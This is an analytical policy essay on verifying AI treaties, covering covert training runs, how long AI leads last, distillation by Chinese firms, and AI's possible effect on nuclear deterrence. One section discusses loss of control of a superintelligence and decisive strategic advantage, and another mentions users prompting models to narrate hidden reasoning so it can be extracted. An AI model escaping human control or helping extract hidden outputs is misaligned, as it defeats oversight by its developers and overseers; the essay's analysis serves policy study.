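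A country with a brilliant model but few factories would have trouble using it against a country with many. Ferguson thinks that, nuclear weapons aside, military power will depend on drone factories, AI, training data and the ability to organise all of these. He puts Ukraine's output at 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day. At that rate, Ukraine could produce in 15 to 30 days the 300,000 drones that a US plan of December 2025 aimed for by 2027. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* raises a related doubt about how much an AI's strategy could achieve. An AGI that could simulate a battle accurately might find the most efficient way through an enemy's defences, but even that way would be "far from free".

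Mitre and Predd's second problem also weakens the case for a strict standard. Mitre told the senators that, in the history of military innovation, being able to adopt a technology mattered more than being first to invent it. If AI shifts power through adoption, a violator would have to spread its model through its armed forces and economy, and rivals would have time to notice. Detecting the training run itself would be essential only if the run led to a wonder weapon.

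Any such weapon would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), a paper on racing to build superintelligence, Katzke and Futerman argue that a new system would give a decisive military advantage only if it both brought an extremely rapid leap in military capability and undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not undermine that ability, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. If he is right, the third premise fails in its strongest form, but a violator could still gain a great deal of power short of dominance.

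### Would rivals have time to respond?

How soon monitors must find a violation depends on how long the steps after training take. Suppose a covert run lasts ten months, copies of the model then spend three months on research, and the violator needs another six months to build a weapon. Rivals who discovered the run halfway through would have 14 months to respond. If they discovered it when training ended, they would have nine. But if the weapon were software that took two weeks to write, they would have only three and a half months after training. The case for requiring detection before a run ends is strongest when research is very fast and the weapon needs no factory.

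Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage would require a sudden leap, because rivals with time to respond could build a comparable model, strengthen their defences or try to disrupt the leader's project. If progress were gradual, other states could keep up with projects of their own. If they saw that they were going to lose, they could intervene long before the leader had won.

Secrecy weakens that argument, because rivals can only respond to a project they know about. A hidden project might improve steadily for two years and still surprise everyone else. Poor monitoring could therefore give a violator some of the benefit of a sudden leap. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a state could hide a project of this size, since it would need massive data centres that satellites could easily see. So their case against the fourth premise depends on good monitoring, at least by national intelligence.

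Bostrom compared when the United States and the Soviet Union acquired six strategic technologies, including the atomic bomb, satellites and missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The gaps ranged from about one month to five years. Such gaps are long compared with a transition from human-level AI to superintelligence that takes weeks, but short compared with one that takes decades. He concluded that two projects would be unlikely to go through a very fast transition at the same time, but that several probably would during a slow one.

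The history of the first atomic bombs also shows that a big lead can be lost. From 1945 to 1949 the United States alone had nuclear weapons, and Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive advantage or been able to get one. Some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, favoured launching or threatening a first strike. The US government instead proposed in 1946 to put nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected the plan, and by 1949 the Soviets had their own bomb.

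The Americans could have tried to prevent that only with an appalling loss of life. Bostrom argues that a sufficiently advanced AI power might be able to disarm every other country with far fewer deaths. If it could do so without killing anyone, it would be far more tempted to try, and it could then stop its rivals from ever catching up. The fifth premise therefore depends on what the leader does as well as on how far ahead it is. A violator that waited might lose its lead, as the Americans lost their nuclear monopoly.

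### If the violator loses control

The argument so far has assumed that the violator controls its model, but many people who want strict limits on AI are more worried that it would not. Loss of control means that people can no longer meaningfully constrain what an AI system does, even when it acts in ways they never intended. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), one of the hardest problems is steering a population of rapidly evolving AIs while they improve one another.

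Scher sees a basic difference between superintelligence and nuclear weapons. A nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage over opponents, but a superintelligence whose goals differed from those its developers intended would, he says, kill its builder along with everyone else. A covert training run could then be catastrophic even if it gave the violator no useful lead, and even if rivals had equally good models or could respond to the violator's new weapons.

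The two dangers call for different verification standards. If the worry is dominance, monitors should concentrate on countries that could use a better model to gain power over others. How large a violation must be to matter then depends on what rivals have, and rivals can also protect themselves by keeping up. If the worry is loss of control, any country or company that could build a sufficiently capable system matters, and a violation is significant if it involves enough training that it might produce one. Keeping up would not protect rivals and might increase the danger.

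Scher's proposal shows how much further monitoring might then have to reach. He describes a threshold equivalent to eight H100s, a commonly used AI chip, which together cost roughly $200,000 to $300,000. The hidden cluster of 10,000 chips in the earlier examples is more than a thousand times larger. He thinks monitors could find the big data centres but is much less sure about the small ones. He also calls the ban on AI research one of the plan's weak points, because compliance looks hard to check.

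However, a government that feared losing control of its AI would have its own reason not to cheat. Katzke and Futerman argue that this risk is greatest in the same circumstances that would make a covert run decisive. If AI improves fast enough to overwhelm every rival, methods for controlling it may not keep up, and its developers will have little time to invent new ones. A violator would therefore be betting that it could control a system stronger than the armed forces of the great powers.

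Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to keep an agreement as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Going by their description of the game, their illustrative payoffs give each state 10 if both comply and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a state thinks its rival will comply with probability p. It should then comply if 10p is more than 2p + (1 − p), which is true whenever p is above 11 per cent. This is why they say that verification could be "far from perfect" and still enable cooperation.

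But Katzke and Futerman's numbers make being cheated only slightly worse than an open race, even though they assume that states regard being at an adversary's mercy as the worst possible outcome. If the victim's payoff is −100 instead of 0, a state needs to be about 93 per cent confident that its rival is complying before it should comply itself. If a lone violator expects to gain more than 10, it should cheat even when it is certain that its rival is complying. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. In that model, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other.

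Which game they are playing depends largely on what each government believes. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on exercises they ran in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to a newly developed AGI. Participants who expected a first-mover advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual processes. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) warns that expecting an overwhelming and lasting advantage could drive an all-out race. Even a mistaken belief in such an advantage could lead a government to break a treaty.

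Fear of losing control may not stop a state from building superintelligence. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to develop it and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead, despite believing that this carries a one-in-ten risk to human survival. If monitoring lowered its estimate of the chance that China would build superintelligence to below 10 per cent, the same reasoning would favour holding back.

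## Do AI leads last, or do rivals catch up?

If rivals usually catch up within months, a covert training run would probably give its owner only a temporary lead. Several organisations have measured how long leads in AI last by taking a follower's model, finding the earliest leading model that did about as well on the same tests, and counting the months between the two releases. Most recent estimates fall between four and eight months.

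### How far behind are the followers?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into a single index. On that index, every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download the weights and run them. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones in October 2025. From January to May 2026 they were about four months behind, or eight points on the index. But the leading models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace eight points would take nearly seven months. Scores jump when new models are released, so a gap in months depends heavily on the dates of a few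 releases, and a difference of two or three months between estimates probably means little.

The choice of tests matters more. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had seen. The model was level with American models about two months old on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, but it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old, on CAISI's own set. CAISI had fixed that set in advance and included tests that were not public.

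CAISI uses the pattern of models' right and wrong answers to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty. It scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, on a scale where every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

Developers can tune their models to well-known tests, which makes trailing models look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A lag of four months on public tests would then mean a true lag of nearly eight.

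Popularity is an even weaker guide. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a leaderboard on which people vote between two models' answers. In March 2026 DeepSeek was 79 points behind Anthropic, the leader. Under the Elo formula used in chess, that gap means people would have preferred Anthropic's answer only about 61 per cent of the time. Both models can probably answer most everyday questions well, so the votes are little help in comparing them on the hardest tasks.

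Governments would worry most about dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested these in the summer of 2026 and reported the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on 70 short hacking tasks, and in a simulated attack on a company's network it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. Open-weight models had been six to ten months behind the frontier through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

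AISI warned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that had made unusually large jumps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that in July the newest Chinese model, Kimi K3, still fell well short. The testers gave it 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never managed the most serious kind of break-in, which lets an attacker run any code, while the best closed models managed it on about 20. On the simulated network it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. By October, Epoch AI put the leading open-weight model six to seven months behind in cyber ability.

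Almost all of these figures describe released models. If a laboratory keeps a stronger model to itself, its lead is longer than outsiders can measure.

### A six-month lead at two speeds

A rival can stay the same number of months behind the leader while the gap in capability grows. If both instead gain a steady 14 index points a year, a leader that is six months ahead stays seven points ahead, and the rival always needs six months to reach the leader's present level.

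Now suppose the leader's pace doubles to 28 points a year while the rival's stays at 14. After a year the leader is 21 points ahead. Even if the leader then stopped, the rival would need 18 months to catch up.

| Months since the leader sped up | Gap in index points | Months the rival needs to reach the leader's present level | Lag as usually measured, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
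| 6 | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| 12 | 21 | 18 | 9 |
| 24 | 35 | 30 | 15 |

The last column measures the lag as the published estimates do, by counting back to when the leader was at the rival's current level. For the first six months after the leader speeds up, the rival is still passing levels that the leader reached before then, so the measured lag stays at six months while the gap in points doubles. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were only about six months old when Epoch AI published its October figure for cyber ability, so that figure could barely begin to reflect whether open-weight models were keeping up with April's jumps.

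If both countries doubled their pace, the lead would still be six months but would grow from seven points to 14. A similar speedup has already happened. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best models have since gained 14 points a year, compared with six for models without reasoning, so a six-month lead is now seven points instead of three. But other laboratories built their own reasoning models within months, so they sped up too.

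Nobody knows how many index points would amount to a decisive advantage. The example shows only that the size of a six-month lead can vary greatly, depending on who is speeding up.

### Falling prices

Roodman and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest model that could reach various scores over time on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

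The price of a given level of AI ability falls fastest just after a model first reaches that level, by about 75-fold a year. At that rate, the ability becomes almost nine times cheaper within six months. Two years later, the rate has slowed to about 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down.

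At first sight this is strong evidence that leads do not last, but the estimate is for the cost of using a model, and a rival also has to be able to build one. In the science example OpenAI made both models, so the price fell without anyone catching up. *The Price of Progress*, another study of AI prices, finds that the cost of running the best models of the day is itself rising 3- to 18-fold a year. Last year's abilities quickly become cheap, while the newest ones still go to whoever can pay for them. (The compute needed to train a model of given ability is falling too, which is a separate problem for compute thresholds.)

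### Learning from a rival's model

One way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer puts many questions to a stronger model, keeps the useful answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. For a paper in November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used these to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

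That case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Distillation is legal and common outside China too, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing systems.

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop quotes their claim that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies described fraudulent accounts and a grey market of intermediaries that hid where requests came from. Some users also asked models to imagine and narrate the reasoning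 behind an answer, to extract reasoning that the provider keeps hidden. The agencies thought the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, but did not say it had directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The American government wants to restrict distillation, and Chinese developers would presumably like credit for their own work, so each side has a reason to favor its own account.

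Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes a rough guess that distillation can make up for having several-fold less compute, but probably not tenfold less. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Distillation works best for narrow skills and when the student model is nearly as large as the teacher. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into one of similar working size, the student scored 94 per cent on a standard mathematics test, against R1's 97. A much smaller student scored 84 per cent on that test, but only 29 per cent on harder competition problems, against R1's 80.

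Rivals can also copy ideas. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Just knowing that something is possible leads other laboratories to put more effort into it. But they still have to work out the details and complete a training run while the leader keeps improving.

The recent lag might therefore not last if the leader became less open. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that distilled models' abilities might not hold up as companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A lack of chips could also hold Chinese companies back. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing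 capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

### Is adoption the bottleneck?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a different reason to think that one training run would not be decisive. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. They expect slow adoption to spread AI's effects over decades, even if the models improve quickly.

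Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with a large electric motor. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor, rearranged their factories around the flow of work and retrained their staff, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous and organisations have to test new systems carefully.

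If they are right, a six-month lead in models matters much less than it seems. Suppose an air force needs four years to incorporate a new model into its planning, training and equipment. A rival that gets a comparable model six months later, and is equally good at adopting it, will also finish six months later. A rival that is better at adoption might finish first. Mitre made a similar point to the Senate about military innovation.

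Recent tests lend this some support. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own work to six models, including the two that top its index, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A country that secretly acquired a better model would probably also need time to learn which tasks the model could do reliably.

But Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their analysis, because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. The quickest way to turn a model into a decisive advantage would also avoid most of the delays they describe. An intelligence agency could use a model to find weaknesses in a rival's networks without persuading millions of people to change how they work. AI developers can use a new model in their own research as soon as training ends. So their argument is persuasive about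 economies and whole armed forces, but much less so about cyber attacks or AI research.

### What changes when the leader is hidden

Rivals could not distill a covert project's model, because distillation requires access to the model and the project would not sell it to the public. They would have no published paper to study, and might not even know that anyone had made an advance. The project's staff would be unlikely to leave for a foreign competitor. Meanwhile, the project could keep using everyone else's models and published ideas. Rivals might still learn something from spies, but the measured lag of four to eight months comes from a market in which followers learn a great deal from leaders, so a covert project's lead could last longer.

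Secrecy would also limit the violator. Copying can bring a follower close to the best existing models, but the follower has to find its own improvements to surpass them. Epoch AI doubts that laboratories with a tenth of the compute can find improvements faster than those with more, because leading companies use most of their compute for experiments. No Chinese model has taken the lead on Epoch's index since 2023. Under the agreement to declare large training runs, a small hidden project would face the same difficulty, so it would probably not get far ahead.

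That reassurance mostly disappears if the agreement halts everyone else. Under the treaty that Scher and his colleagues propose, rivals would stop while the violator advanced. Suppose the violator works at half the pace of today's leading laboratories, because it has fewer chips and has to hide. After two years it would have made a year's worth of progress at today's pace, or 14 index points, and its rivals none. The rivals would then have to reassemble research teams and restart large clusters before they could begin to catch up. We can infer little from today's lags about how long that would take, because no leading country has ever stopped AI development and then tried to restart it.

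### How gradual progress could still be decisive

A lead could also be decisive in open competition if everyone's progress became much faster. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, made this case in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). For the sake of argument, he accepted Paul Christiano's expectation that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Progress would be continuous and involve many projects. Even so, Kokotajlo thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project would be able to gain a decisive advantage.

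A lead is worth more when progress is faster, as in Bostrom's example of two projects six months apart. During the industrial age, a country with weapons 30 years ahead of its enemy's could often have won a war easily. If progress were ten times as fast, a three-year lead would give the same advantage, and if it were a hundred times as fast, a lead of under four months would be enough. A six-month lead, roughly what followers face today, would equal five years of industrial-age progress at ten times the speed, and the other side might well still be able to defend itself. At a hundred times the speed, it would equal 50 years, and the other side almost certainly could not defend itself.

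This calculation assumes that the lag stays the same length while everything else speeds up. If followers also used AI to copy and build things faster, the lag might shrink, and the leader's advantage might not grow much. Whether the lag shrinks depends on what slows followers down. AI could quickly rewrite a program or repeat an experiment, but it could do little to help a country short of chips.

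Automated AI research is the most likely way for the leader alone to speed up, as in the worked example. The leader has better AI researchers to copy and, at present, more chips to run them on. Automated research could therefore widen the gap even if each side's share of the chips stayed the same. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the effect in *Keeping up with the GPTs* as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. In October, David Owen and Lynette Bye, also of Epoch AI, wrote that AI could not yet automate AI research.

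Forecasters disagree about how soon AI will match the best human experts. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, when he published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it had advanced so quickly in mathematics.

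Two weeks later Patel published a discussion, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, in which the researcher Ege Erdil expected a longer wait, with a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. But he gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

If two governments signed a ten-year agreement in 2027, by Patel's forecast AI would surpass the best experts within the agreement's first three years. By Erdil's median forecast, full automation would come three years after the agreement expired. For most of the time before then, today's lags might be a fair guide to how quickly rivals catch up. But even a government that trusted Erdil's forecast would have to allow for a one-in-five chance of an intelligence explosion within two years of signing. It could reasonably want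 a stricter standard than today's lags alone would justify, or at least the right to tighten the standard if AI research began to accelerate.

### Evidence that would favour each side

The tolerant standard would gain support if Chinese and open-weight models were still about half a year behind on private tests in 2028 and the gap in index points had not widened, especially if American companies had blocked most distillation by then. The evidence would be stronger still if a laboratory independently matched a model that its rival had never released, because that is the closest thing in open competition to catching up with a covert project.

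The case for a stricter standard would strengthen if one developer improved faster than its rivals for a year or more, particularly if it had automated much of its research. Analysts should look for this in the gap in points, because the lag in months would take longer to change. If the developer then kept its best models to itself, outsiders might not see a change in either the gap or the lag.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view would look stronger if armed forces with access to the best models still needed years to change how they fought. It would look much weaker if one of them used a lead of a few months to gain an ability its rivals could not counter for years.

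## Could a lead in AI overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent?

A country with a large lead in AI would still have to fear a nuclear-armed rival, unless it could use that lead to disarm the rival. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, considered how likely that is in a Foreign Affairs article, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, and on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They say an attacker could try to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once (a "splendid first strike"), block the order to retaliate, or shoot down the missiles the rival launched. They expect AI to help with all three, but they doubt that it would make a government confident enough to attack.

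### The 2017 warning about silos and sensors

Even before today's AI, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better computers were making nuclear forces easier to destroy. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* summarises their case. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. If an attacker aimed two warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead succeeded or failed independently, about 166 silos would have survived in 1985 and about two in 2017.

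A country under attack could launch its silo missiles before the attacker's warheads arrived. Land-based missiles take roughly 30 minutes to travel between the United States and Russia or China. China is improving its early warning, and in December 2024 it launched several long-range missiles in quick succession, according to the Arms Control Association.

Lieber and Press also thought that hidden weapons were becoming easier to find. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. By 2017 the United States had better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors. Lieber and Press expected that the most powerful countries could protect their forces but weaker ones would struggle to. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas replied that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical reason to doubt that American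 submarines would survive.

### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines across tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean. Modern submarines are so quiet that some have collided underwater. AI might pick out faint sounds that people miss and combine them with magnetic readings and satellite images of wakes.

In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), Eli Sanchez of MIT reviewed the technologies proposed for detecting missile submarines and concluded that they were highly unlikely to pose a serious threat to the submarines in the coming decades. Only one use of AI, analysing the sounds that underwater microphones pick up, seemed able to improve detection, and Sanchez expected the improvement to be gradual. In a talk on the same subject, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez said that quantum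 sensors do not address the problems that now limit detection, and that satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond what looks plausible in the foreseeable future.

Better instruments may do little to help find submarines. A submarine's magnetic disturbance, for example, weakens with the cube of distance, so a detector ten times as sensitive works only 2.15 times as far away. The number of detectors needed to cover a stretch of ocean would fall less than fivefold. Cutting that number a hundredfold would require detectors a thousand times as sensitive, and they would still have to distinguish submarines from natural variations in the magnetic field.

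Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation is more worried. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale argues that the main obstacle to tracking submarines is cost, and that a country with much better AI could cheaply build radar and laser satellites to locate them and underwater drones to follow them. Sanchez's review, which considers the physical limits of each kind of sensor, is the better guide to technology that engineers can already foresee.

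But AI might discover methods that nobody foresees. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast, so that by 2040 the field has made a century's progress. One possible route is superconducting sensors, which are extremely sensitive to the magnetic effects of metal hulls but have to be kept very cold. They would be more practical to deploy if AI found a material that worked at higher temperatures. Researchers have not confirmed such a breakthrough.

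The side hiding its submarines can use new technology too. It could broadcast recordings of a submarine or send out underwater drones that imitate one. Stefanick (2025) argues that the technologies for finding an enemy's submarines can also protect one's own. Russia and China usually keep theirs near home, where sensors and other forces can guard them. According to Horowitz (2026) in *China's Undersea Strategy*, China is also partway through arguably the most consequential expansion of undersea power since the Cold War.

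An attacker would have to find every submarine, since one can carry as many as 200 warheads. If ten were at sea and the attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, it would have only a 60 per cent chance of destroying them all. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying all ten, it would need a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each.

The United States held a long lead in undersea warfare during the Cold War. Lieber and Press say that for parts of that period it trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Long (2026), in *History, Strategy, and Technology*, writes that American dominance under the sea began to erode only at the very end of the Cold War, and then only modestly. Paul Bracken of Yale expects AI to make submarines and other moving targets trackable, but argues in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026) that no technological advantage lasts very long. The Cold War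 record counts against that argument. Even with this lead, however, the United States never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union, which also had missiles on land.

### Tracking mobile launchers

AI should help more on land. Satellites and other sensors already collect more data than analysts can examine, and military parades provide plenty of pictures of launchers for training a program to recognise them. Acting on the data faster would also reduce the number of warheads an attacker needs. In the earlier example, it took 400 warheads to cover everywhere a launcher could reach in two hours. If the attacker could fire as soon as a satellite picture arrived, a launcher travelling at 50 kilometres an hour could get only 25 kilometres away during the missile's 30-minute flight, and 25 warheads would cover the area. If the missile came from a nearby submarine and took ten minutes,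 three would be enough.

The defender can cheaply undo much of that gain. A launcher that drives twice as fast can be anywhere in four times the area. Adding three convincing decoys for every launcher also quadruples the number of warheads the attacker needs. Crews can move at night or under cloud, hide in tunnels, or cover stretches of road with netting.

In an MIT doctoral thesis, MacDonald (2021) found that an attacker would need at least 50 radar satellites to track mobile missiles, costing a few hundred billion dollars in total. Countermeasures that were cheap or already available could defeat them. MacDonald's later paper, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, considered several kinds of sensor working together. It concluded that simple changes in how crews operate would still protect mobile missiles today, and that technical countermeasures could protect them into the near future.

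### Disrupting command and control

A country cannot retaliate unless somebody detects the attack, decides what to do and gets an order to the forces. Lalwani counts more than 150 systems in the American network for doing this, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some countries' command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, so knowing where they were would not help an attacker much.

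Winter-Levy thinks cyber attacks are the most plausible way for AI to weaken a nuclear deterrent, and also the hardest to assess. AI models can already break into simulated company networks. A successful attack on a nuclear network might delay retaliation long enough for the attacker to find and destroy more weapons. But the attacker would probably need to keep secret access for a long time, and if the other side discovered the intrusion, it might think a nuclear attack was about to begin. Because of this risk, the attacker could not test its software on the real network and would have to practise on a model built from incomplete intelligence.

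Cutting off the leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, to be opened if the commander concludes that the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system called Perimeter, which could enable a launch without further action from the leadership. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long suggests that a leader unwilling to name a successor or trust the generals might be tempted to have an AI imitate his or her nuclear decisions after death. Long considers this among the most dangerous of the possible uses.

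The United States and China publicly agreed in November 2024 that people must control nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, add that nuclear operations are a low priority in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, though the Pentagon is using AI to help secure its nuclear networks.

### The price of missile defence

Missile defences have less than 30 minutes to track what may be hundreds of missiles, tell the warheads from decoys and hit them as they travel at 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy says the United States may spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a defence that stopped 99 per cent of warheads would let through about five of the 535 American submarine warheads that survived in the New START example.

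As Wiesner warned, a defence would be far more useful after a successful first strike. If the victim had only 20 warheads left, the same defence would have an 82 per cent chance of stopping them all. The victim might still have other ways to deliver a bomb, such as Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing, or a weapon smuggled in beforehand.

Pimpale compares what each side has to spend. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defence loses the race. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the missile's price stayed the same, the defence would win. That would require a hundredfold reduction, but Pimpale forecasts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, which would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile.

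Even a tenfold saving would require cuts beyond research, administration and sales. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and development make up 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work at no cost, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. To reach tenfold, the companies would also have to cut their remaining costs, mostly manufacturing and materials, by about 70 to 80 per cent. Some of those costs cover research done by suppliers, who recover it through their prices. A device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. So a tenfold saving is possible, but only if the suppliers automate as well.

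### How much warning would a rival get?

Winter-Levy compares how fast AI produces a military advantage with how fast other states can protect their forces. If the advantage comes faster, an attack may look possible for a time. Rivals would notice a state building tens of thousands of interceptors or filling the ocean with sensors, and they could start responding before the work was finished. Better software for analysing existing intelligence would be nearly invisible, so it is the more worrying result of a hidden training run.

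Rivals might also be slow to believe the evidence. In the Federation of American Scientists' report, Ankit Panda writes that well after the Soviet Union's first nuclear test in 1949, President Truman still seems to have doubted that it had the bomb. An AI breakthrough might leave much less evidence than a nuclear explosion.

An army can respond to a new threat with nets and decoys within months, but a new class of submarine takes over a decade. The United States formally began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that if AI greatly speeds up science, countries that take this long to modify their forces may be unable to stay ahead of new threats.

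If an AI system reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons, a president would still have to believe that it had identified every decoy, and then launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons in an untested operation. Winter-Levy thinks these political and institutional obstacles would outlast the technical ones, even if AI improved from below human level to far above it within months. But he and Lalwani accept that such rapid progress could change their conclusion.

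A government might also settle for partial success. Many academics think that destroying 90 per cent of a great power's weapons would be pointless, because the rest would still devastate the attacker. But US policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A country that could use AI to limit the damage from retaliation might therefore take more risks in a crisis.

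### Why 95 per cent confidence might be enough, and 80 per cent too little

An attacker with a 20 per cent chance of disarming its rival would face an 80 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that even a low probability of one weapon surviving might deter an attack. It may therefore seem odd for a country to worry if it were only 80 per cent confident that it could retaliate.

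In a crisis, a government that is less confident it could retaliate might be more willing to prepare to launch at the first warning of an attack. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance its rival will attack. If it is 95 per cent confident that it could retaliate, it sees a 0.5 per cent chance that the rival will attack and disarm it. If it is 80 per cent confident, it sees a 2 per cent chance. Preparing to launch at the first warning would remove that danger but bring, say, a 1 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war over a false alarm. If the government thinks the two outcomes are equally bad, it should wait when it is 95 per cent confident and prepare to launch when it is 80 per cent confident.

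Its rival would then have more reason to fear an attack and might make similar preparations. If the first government then raised its estimate of the chance of an attack to 30 per cent, launching on warning would look safer even at 95 per cent confidence, because the chance of being disarmed would now be 1.5 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show how AI could make war more likely even if a first strike remained a bad gamble.

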